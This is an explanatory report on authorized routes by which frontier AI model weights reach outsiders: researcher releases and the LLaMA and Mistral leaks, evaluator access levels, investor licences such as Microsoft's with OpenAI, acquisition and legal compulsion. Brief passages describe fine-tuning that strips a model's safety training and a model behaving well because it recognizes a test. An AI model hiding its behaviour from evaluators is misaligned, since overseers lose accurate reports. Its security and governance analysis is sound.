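# Authorized access to frontier AI model weights: partners, acquirers and legal compulsion

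## Model weights and who can lawfully hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a very large set of weights that determine how that structure turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using a huge body of data until the outputs become useful, and the developer then saves the weights as files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

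Model weights can leave a developer lawfully as well as through theft. A company may give them to researchers, license them to an investor, run them on a partner's computers or come under a new owner, and a government or court may order access. These routes are authorized because someone outside the developer gets the weights through its consent, a change of ownership or a legal order. They matter most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

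Publishing weights for anyone to download is a separate matter. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, excludes public models because protecting one copy has no value once anyone can get another. Authorized access gives the weights to a particular recipient, so how well that recipient protects them still matters.

### What a copy makes possible

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compared these with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. The prices are old now, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures. To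 run a model, a holder needs hardware and knowledge of its architecture as well as the weights. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from the files anyway.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. When a customer uses the model through an application programming interface (API), each request goes to computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, so the developer can log requests, limit their number, block those its filters flag and close the account. Somebody who runs the model on separate hardware sends the developer nothing to log or block. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, said in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that monitoring "no longer matters because you're running it independently".

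The training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests travels with the files, but it is weak protection against a holder, who can train the model further on other examples (fine-tuning). In one of the experiments that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an old model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists resistance to such tampering as a research goal, and it calls for worst-case assessments of downloadable models to include malicious fine-tuning. A private recipient with the complete, readable files has the same technical power as a member of the public who downloads an open model. The restraints on the recipient are its contract and its own good conduct.

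Model weights are large, but a fast link can transfer them in minutes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the time doubles. RAND considered size helpful to defenders because a developer can more easily notice or prevent the copying of terabytes, and its stricter benchmarks include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Limiting the same link to 10 megabits per second would make the one-byte transfer take more than nine days. But such a limit only helps against transfers the developer does not want, because on an authorized route the developer, or whoever now directs it, can lift the limit.

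Once someone has shared a copy of a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall it. The recipient's files are identical to the sender's and work without any connection to the sender. By contrast, a customer whose API account is closed keeps only past outputs. A holder of the files can promise to delete them and produce deletion logs, but cannot prove that no backup survives. Once the files spread in public, there is no complete list of people to ask to delete them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; one was Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had been voluntarily sharing with outsiders.

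In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo acknowledged that newer models reduce the value of an old one where countries compete for the most capable systems, though a stolen model might still give the thief years of advantage. He worried more that somebody would use a model to do something terrible, a danger that remains even if the developer has a better model a few months later.

### Access, inspection, hosting and delivery

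People often confuse four arrangements that are all called "access to a model." They differ in where the weights are stored and what the outsider is allowed to do. Here, a holder is any organization that has a copy of the weights on systems it controls, whether or not it is allowed to use them.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | What the outsider may do | Is the outsider a holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
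| API access | With the developer or its host | Send inputs and receive outputs | No |
| Inspection in place | With the developer or its host | Examine the model's internals, sometimes fine-tune it | No |
| Hosting without a right of use | On the host's systems | Store and run the model for the developer | Yes |
| Licence with a delivered copy | On the recipient's systems | Run the model within the terms of the licence | Yes |

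API access is the most familiar of these, and most outside evaluators get this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it black-box access, meaning the evaluator can query the model and observe its outputs but cannot see the weights or intermediate computations.

Evaluators can study a model's internals without holding its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes black-box access from two deeper grades. Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds a full view of activations (the values that pass between the model's layers) and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the result). Even with white-box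 access, evaluators can do much of this work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's premises.

An evaluator who only inspects a model may still be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture from token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could allow someone to recover internal parameters or even weights. The line between inspecting and copying therefore depends partly on how much an evaluator is allowed to extract and how closely the developer watches.

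A cloud host, a company on whose computers a developer trains or runs its model, has the model's files but no right to use them for its own ends. If the host can read the files, the contract is the main barrier to misuse. If the developer encrypts them and keeps the keys, the host may be unable to use its copy, but the processor has to be able to read a model to run it. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that decrypts data only inside a protected area, which the machine's operator cannot inspect. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for protecting weights, though RAND described it as not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

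A company that receives a copy of the weights under a licence has both the files and permission to use them. RAND calls the technical arrangement on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently. A licence alone doesn't show that a company has the weights, since a contract can entitle it to use a developer's models while every file stays on the developer's servers. Nor does having the weights on site show that an organization's staff can access them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model, and OpenAI describes the deployment as a shared resource for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The weights of o3 were therefore on a machine at a government site, but laboratory staff might only have been able to send prompts to the model, without being able to read or move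 the files.

### Consent, ownership and legal order

The legal basis for access determines who can set conditions on it. When the developer consents, it chooses the recipient and can negotiate security, permitted uses and the return or deletion of the files. Research access, investors' licences, cloud hosting and installations at customers' sites all rely on the developer's consent.

After a change of control, a transaction that puts a different person or company in charge of the developer, the weights can stay on the same servers, managed by the same staff. A monitoring system that looks for unusual transfers then has nothing to detect on the day of the sale. The new owner can later order a copy, and the employees who make it are following instructions from their own management. Some buyers do face outside checks, such as review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States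 (CFIUS), which examines certain foreign investments for national security risk.

Compelled access is access to a model, its weights or its developer's services that a public authority obtains through a legal order, whether or not the developer and its owners agree. One power discussed in this context is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. An order might require only an API account or a supervised inspection, which would have far smaller consequences for security than handing over the weights.

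Real cases will mix partnership, acquisition and legal compulsion. A developer may sign a contract because it expects a legal order if it refuses, and a buyer may take over a company that has already licensed its weights to someone else. It seems cleanest to classify each transfer by the formal act that permits it and to describe any pressure behind it separately.

A person with authorized access to model weights can still steal them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of the know-how behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the words "without authorization" to the transfer rather than the login, so an insider who may lawfully see a secret acts without authorization by passing it to someone who may not. The same test suits weights. An engineer who sells the files to a competitor has stolen them, even if the engineer logged in with a valid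 password, and a researcher who receives a copy by consent and posts it online has leaked it.

### Five questions for every route

The routes differ enough in law and in engineering that a common set of questions helps:

1. Who authorizes it? The answer may be a manager, a board, a buyer or a judge, and it matters whether the developer can refuse.
2. What moves? Possibly nothing, possibly an encrypted copy, possibly readable files together with code and staff.
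3. Who protects the copy once it has moved, and to what standard?
4. Can the recipient pass it on? Subcontractors and later owners count. A flow-down clause, which obliges a recipient and its own subcontractors to meet the security duties of the party above it, only helps if somebody wrote one into the contract.
5. Can anyone undo it? Ending a right of use is often possible. Getting back every copy is a different task.

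Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that whoever obtains frontier weights can use the model's capabilities without further research. The know-how behind the model can improve several later generations, provided that the recipient has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A transaction that includes the research team as well as the weights may therefore transfer more than one that includes only the weights.

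The protection of model weights is usually described in RAND's terms. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity. OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC3 includes a developer's own insiders. OC5 is a top-priority state operation comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe systems meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases a data-centre standard on RAND's highest level.

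A security level describes a system rather than a model, so a copy of the weights is only as secure as the system that holds it. If a developer guards its weights at SL4 and sends a copy to a partner that operates at SL2, a capable attacker can target the partner instead. Small risks also add up quickly. In an example from Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of never leaking them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. By the same calculation, ten organizations that each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping their copy safe would together have about a 60 per cent chance of no loss. These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats the holders as independent when some of them surely share suppliers and weaknesses, but each added holder is still another place from which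 the weights can be stolen or leaked.

Developers choose their defences partly by using attack vector inventories, which list the distinct ways an attacker could obtain model weights. RAND's inventory has 38 entries, and the study behind it covers only "theft, copying, or mimicry". A signed licence, a completed purchase or a valid court order does not fit easily into those categories, but any of them can give the weights to a new holder with weaker defences or different aims. Whether lists of theft methods give these routes too little weight depends on how often each route delivers a usable copy, and on whether the lists already cover, under another name, what can go wrong afterwards.

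## Weights given to researchers, evaluators and early customers

The simplest form of authorized access is for a developer to send the weight files to people it has chosen. At least twice, and probably three times, the files then ended up online for anyone to download. RAND counts one irreversible leak, or arguably two, based on press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The image generator Stable Diffusion seems to have leaked in the same way in August 2022, although the evidence is thinner. No account of these leaks describes a break-in at the developer.

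### LLaMA, February to June 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers had the resources to run large models, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Meta therefore offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence. It accepted applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, decided each one individually, and gave approved applicants a download link.

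On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had compared the files with Meta's official release and found that they matched. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was now the most powerful language model the public could download.

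Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread the files, described the next few hours in an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023). His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces that had already arrived and found the link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and he could download the files straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at that speed, so Presser's claim that he was experimenting within half an hour is plausible.

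He told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later Presser had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people took it from there. He took part in the leak and welcomed it, so his account is not neutral, but it shows that Meta could disable the link and do little about the copies already stored elsewhere.

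Presser also guessed that Meta's records would let it identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent to one it had sent out. Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge and said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

Meta's lawyers and contractors responded to the leak with copyright claims. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported in the week after the leak that the company appeared to be filing takedown requests. In a notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to block access to Presser's repository, llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own machines.

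Meta kept sharing models. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices, and Meta later launched Llama 2.

In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread because it had so little protection. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards had been in place to stop a recipient from publishing the files. The senators feared fraud and malware, but after three months they could point only to modest uses. Some people had automated their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, which they soon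 withdrew because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

### Mistral and Stable Diffusion

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model beat every other language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware but makes it somewhat less accurate.

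Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X a few days later and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. He wrote that the leaked files were a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch did not name the customer, describe the terms on which it held the model or explain how Mistral knew who was responsible, so the attribution rests on his word.

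Mistral seems to have made no effort to get the files back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to have the model removed. In the discussion under his comment, *Might consider attribution*, users said that others had already converted the files back to a higher-precision format that allowed further training. One user pointed out that the conversion doesn't restore the accuracy lost in quantizing.

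Stable Diffusion had followed a similar path in 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first stage in which researchers could get the weights with permission, and said a public release would follow soon. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records that the model "reportedly" leaked on 4chan before its release and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry relies on a single press article and does not identify the leaker. ActuIA, a French publication about AI, also reported a leak before the public release. The security stakes were low because Stability AI was about to publish almost the same weights. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the public version as only "a few extra training steps" beyond the researchers' version.

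Nevo, of RAND, thinks these cases don't show very much about a developer that really wants to keep its weights private. He told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had given LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to publish it anyway. He described the Mistral model as more capable than the ones the company gave away but less capable than its best, and he considered Mistral lax about it too. Neither leak was the kind his study was meant to prevent.

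Nevo is right that neither company treated its model as a critical secret, so the leaks are poor evidence of how often a careful developer's partners would leak. They are more useful for judging what happens after a leak, because a careful developer's files would be just as easy to copy and as hard to recall.

### Why vetting and licences failed

Vetting has to be right about every recipient. Suppose a developer sends its weights to 500 recipients who act independently, and wants a 90 per cent chance that none of them leaks. If *p* is the chance that any one recipient leaks, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ must be at least 0.9, so *p* can be no higher than about 1 in 4,700. A developer cannot establish from an application form that a stranger is that unlikely to leak. With five recipients, *p* could be as high as about 1 in 48, which is still demanding, but a company can make that sort of judgement about people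 it knows.

A list of recipients also understates how many people can copy the files. Mistral chose its early customers, but according to Mensch the leaker was a customer's employee, whom Mistral may never have considered. A developer that vets an organization relies on that organization to vet its own staff and limit which of them can read the files.

A licence gives a recipient a reason to comply, since the developer can sue or refuse to share the next model. That reason is stronger for a company with money and a reputation to lose than for an individual who can post anonymously and doubts that anyone will find out. A licence does not bind people who download a leaked copy, because they never agreed to it. Meta had to rely on copyright against them, and a copyright notice only helps if the website that receives it acts on it.

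Once the LLaMA files had spread, no licence term could have recovered them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US research organization, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies like Meta and the academics they share research with.

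### Marking each copy

A developer that has to deliver copies can at least make each one different. The idea is to hide a pattern in the weights that identifies the recipient, often called a fingerprint or a watermark. (The same word also describes hidden patterns in the text or images that a model produces, which serve a different purpose.)

In a simple version, the developer picks a set of weights and nudges each one up or down by too little to affect how the model performs. It uses a different combination of nudges for each recipient and records them in a register. If a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones to recover the combination, then looks it up in the register. Ten nudges would be enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart, because ten choices between up and down give 1,024 combinations. In practice the developer would repeat the pattern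 across many weights, so that damage to some of them would not point to the wrong recipient.

Quantizing damages such a pattern because it rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. If marking shifts each weight by one hundredth of the gap between two permitted values, only about one marked weight in 100 will round differently. But a developer that had marked a million weights could still find about 10,000 differences, provided it could repeat the leaker's rounding. Further training also blurs the pattern. Two recipients can compare their copies and average out the differences, which is probably the hardest attack to defend against.

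A user in the Hugging Face discussion wondered whether the leaker had quantized Mistral's model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantized version, which fits Mensch's description. Mensch never said what kind of watermark it was, and Mistral may have found the leaker another way, for example because only one customer had that version.

Meta probably didn't mark each recipient's copy of LLaMA. Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the official ones, which would be surprising if Meta had altered the weights for each recipient. The best clue to the leaker's identity was the download link in the torrent, which a more careful person would have left out.

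A more basic limit is that marking only helps after a leak, except that it may deter a recipient who knows about the mark and expects consequences. It does not stop a recipient who doesn't care, or a thief who breaks into the recipient's systems. If the weights are stolen, the mark will point to the recipient rather than the thief. The developer can then stop sending new models to a recipient that cannot keep them safe.

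### Studying a model without receiving it

The senators asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers an API or letting them run LLaMA in a restricted environment that Meta controlled, and when it thought handing over the full model was necessary. These are still the right questions to ask about auditors and safety evaluators, who want to find out what a frontier model can do and rarely need a copy of it.

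There is a strong case for giving researchers and evaluators more than an API. A tester who can only send prompts sees only how the model responds to the prompts they thought of. If the model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or has learned to refuse. Fine-tuning can settle this, because the tester can train the refusals away and see what the model can do. Nevo listed the weakness of such guardrails among the lessons of the LLaMA leak, and nobody can learn that about a model without some way to retrain it. Access to the model's internal activations could also help when a model behaves well in a test because it recognizes the test.

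Blumenthal and Hawley criticized Meta but accepted a version of this argument, writing that a full model allows kinds of research and testing that are "not as readily achievable" with closed systems.

But none of these methods, even the deeper grades of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, requires the weights to leave the developer. The developer can limit how much data comes out and close the account when the work ends. An evaluator could still leak what they learned, but could not post the whole model online as LLaMA's leaker did.

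Evaluators without a copy of the weights lose independence. The developer can watch which tests they run and may be able to prepare for them. It can also withdraw access after an unwelcome result. Evaluators have to trust that the model on the developer's servers is the one customers will use, and once the developer retires it, nobody outside can repeat the work. A researcher with a copy has none of these problems, so the scientific case for Meta's original policy was stronger than it seemed after the leak.

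For the most capable models, inspection on the developer's own systems still seems better than handing over the weights. A contract can restore much of the independence that evaluators lose this way by requiring the developer not to look at the tests, to keep the model available for a fixed period and to let the evaluator publish without the developer's approval. If the developer breaks these terms, the evaluator can say so publicly and the developer can correct the problem, but nobody can undo a leak of the weights. Researchers who mainly need a model whose internals they can study can use one that its developer has already published.

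All of this access is voluntary, and the developer decides how much to give an evaluator. A public authority with legal powers, such as the European Commission, may be able to require more.

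## Investors' licence rights to a developer's models

An investor can ask a developer for rights to its models in return for funding. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best-documented example. By April 2026, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). A company in that position wants to keep its rights if it falls out with the developer or the developer collapses. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

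The two companies have published only summaries of their agreement. These are fairly precise about which models Microsoft may use and until when, but they don't specify whether or how Microsoft receives the weights.

### The terms of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, as OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business. Microsoft now held roughly 27 per cent of that business, a stake worth about $135 billion. The agreement divides Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two groups with different end dates, according to the announcement that both companies published (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025).

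Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They now include models that OpenAI makes after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but the companies did not publish a definition. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

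Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research IP" end sooner, when the panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. Research IP covers the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, and includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research.

OpenAI wrote that, beyond those internal models, research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code (which runs a trained model) or fine-tuning code. It added that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". The exclusion therefore favours Microsoft, because research IP's earlier end date does not apply to the weights of a released model.

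In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Neither company mentioned research IP.

| What Microsoft has rights to | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
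| Confidential development methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Models only for internal use or research | Same as development methods | Not mentioned |
| Architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code of other models | Microsoft keeps its rights, with no separate end date | Not mentioned |

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in 2029 and sells access to it. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to that model last through 2032, even if the panel verifies AGI before then. The rights to the weights presumably last as long, since a licence to a model is of little use without them. If OpenAI instead keeps the model for its own researchers, Microsoft's rights last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

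That assumes an internal model's weights have the same end date as the model itself. One could also read the announcement as putting all weights outside research IP, including those of internal models. But then the earlier end date for internal models would be almost pointless, because somebody with rights to the weights and the inference code can run the model. The first reading seems more likely, though only the contract can settle it.

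The difference matters because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. Until the research rights end, Microsoft has rights to models that no customer can use, presumably including any that OpenAI holds back because it considers them unsafe. After that, OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft by not releasing it, but it would lose the sales. The announcement does not cover a model that OpenAI builds for research and later decides to sell.

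It is also unclear whether AGI still affects the research rights. The April amendment made OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Foley concludes that this removed the AGI condition on those payments. The end date for the research rights is a separate term that may not have changed.

Under the October agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights would have lasted until AGI, but since April OpenAI has been free to license the same models to others. The exclusivity was a commercial term, but it also limited how many companies could lawfully hold OpenAI's weights. Amazon is an obvious candidate for a second licence, since Foley reports that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Her account covers chips and the sale of OpenAI's services through Amazon's cloud, but does not mention a licence to the models.

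An investor's rights can also restrict the spread of weights. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. OpenAI said it was "now able" to do this, which suggests that the earlier agreement had restricted such releases.

### What the companies have not published

When Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, it decided on each applicant individually, and the model already existed. OpenAI has agreed to license models it has not yet built, including models more capable than any it has now. It may be able to refuse to hand over a model that turns out to be dangerous, but the only published condition is the phrase about safety guardrails, which applies to models made after AGI. The companies have not explained who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

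Microsoft and OpenAI have not said when Microsoft would receive the models, or which versions, either. Microsoft might receive every model's files when training ends, only when OpenAI releases the model, or only if Microsoft asks. It might also receive an early version that OpenAI has not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft already has many of OpenAI's models on its machines, because it has been OpenAI's main cloud host and sells access to the same models through its cloud service, Azure. It may therefore not need a delivery, provided it can read the copies it hosts.

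The published terms contain no security standard for Microsoft's copies, no limit on how many employees may read them and no duty to tell OpenAI about a breach. The full contract may well contain all three. The public also cannot tell whether Microsoft may give copies to subsidiaries, contractors or customers, or whether a company that bought part of Microsoft's business would inherit the licence.

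The companies did publish one term about what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's IP. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that AGI has been reached, the resulting models are subject to "compute thresholds", which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. This looks like a high ceiling on the computing power Microsoft may use. The agreement therefore provides for the possibility that Microsoft will build its own frontier models with OpenAI's IP. It is unclear whether Microsoft may train OpenAI's weights further or only use its methods.

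The end date is also ambiguous. Rights that run "through 2032" could mean that Microsoft must then stop using OpenAI's models and delete its copies. They could also mean that Microsoft receives no new models after 2032 but may permanently keep using the ones it has.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has seen much more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers from companies for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

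The FTC asked for all the agreements, including side letters, and for the reasons behind them. It also asked for evidence of each partner's influence over the other, internal analyses of competition, documents about exclusive or privileged access, and whatever the companies had already told other governments. The companies provided information through September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), published that January, describes what staff found.

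FTC staff anonymized or combined many of their findings to protect trade secrets and blacked out names and passages throughout. They often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without identifying it. They also warned that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis and that its findings might not apply to other partnerships. The study predates both revisions of the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement. Because the FTC was studying competition, it did not ask in any of its five requests how the partners protected model files.

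The staff described models, training methods and source code as valuable IP, and found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud companies access to some of these technologies, sometimes with rights to test or commercialize them. "Multiple" means at least two of the three partnerships, and Anthropic was a party to two, so at least one of its partners, Amazon and Google, must have had such access. But neither necessarily had a licence to the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model. The access might have been to training methods rather than models, and a right to commercialize a model might only be a right to resell access to it.

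The staff also referred to "explicit model sharing agreements" as one way the cloud companies learned how their partners develop models. They did not name the parties or say whether sharing a model meant delivering its weights.

Much of what the cloud companies gained was know-how. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, where they might spend most of their time. A respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about IP and technology. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. An internal document warned of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. This knowledge would make a copy of the weights more useful to an investor than to someone who had only the files.

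The investors' formal control over the developers looks weaker. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. According to press reports, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights. The staff found that consultation rights varied, as did the companies' use of them.

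A right to advise the developer or hear about its plans does not entitle an investor to a copy of a model. A parity term can have more effect on where copies are kept. Under such a term, at least one developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it offered through its own API, and could not release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud. If the partner's cloud runs the model on the partner's machines, those machines must have a copy by the day of release.

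Two of the commissioners accepted only part of the study. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the study's "more granular understanding" of the partnerships but dissented from Section 5, where the staff discussed possible effects on competition and referred to model sharing agreements. Ferguson also wrote his own statement. Holyoak did not specifically dispute the main finding about access to core technologies, which comes from an earlier section.

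In a post published with the study, the FTC listed as an open question how cloud companies share information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams. This also matters for security, because without a strict internal barrier, a cloud company's own researchers who are building a rival model might be able to learn from the hosted copy.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

None of the terms made public so far gives Anthropic's investors a licence like Microsoft's. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026) lists and describes the filing's 33 exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's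 cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Rijo's list does not include a licence to Anthropic's models.

The terms he describes mostly concern money and chips. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion, has committed up to $15 billion more and has an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent.

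Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, which earned 48 per cent of its revenue this way in the first half of 2026. Anthropic describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A company can resell access to a model without having the right to use the weights for its own research. Amazon may therefore be in a very different legal position from Microsoft, even if both have a developer's models on their servers.

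The investors' money has not bought them control of Anthropic either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

The exhibits contain no licence, but this is only modest evidence that none exists. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, as US rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and not material. A licence could be in one of those passages or in a contract that Anthropic did not file. The FTC's finding about "multiple partnerships" is another reason for caution. However, a right to use all of Anthropic's models for years would matter a great deal to anyone buying its shares, so Anthropic would find it hard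 to justify leaving it out as immaterial.

OpenAI has not yet made a comparable filing public. It announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (8 June 2026) that it had submitted a draft and had not decided when to sell shares. It has since put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

OpenAI warned prospective investors in a private document that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their commercial partnership. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* quotes the passage, which does not cover what Microsoft could keep or use if the partnership ended.

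### A capable competitor or a safer custodian

Licences like Microsoft's arguably spread frontier weights to the companies best placed to exploit them. All three cloud companies in the FTC's study develop their own models. Unlike many potential thieves, they have the chips and engineers to run a partner's model at scale and train it further. Microsoft also has explicit permission to compete with OpenAI in pursuing AGI.

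A licence also means that the developer no longer decides alone how its model is used. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous ability in a model after releasing it, OpenAI could withdraw the model from its own customers, but Microsoft could continue to run it unless the contract required Microsoft to stop. The same problem would arise if OpenAI paused work on a line of models and Microsoft wanted to continue. Microsoft might make the better decision in either case, but the model would stay in use as long as either company chose to keep running it.

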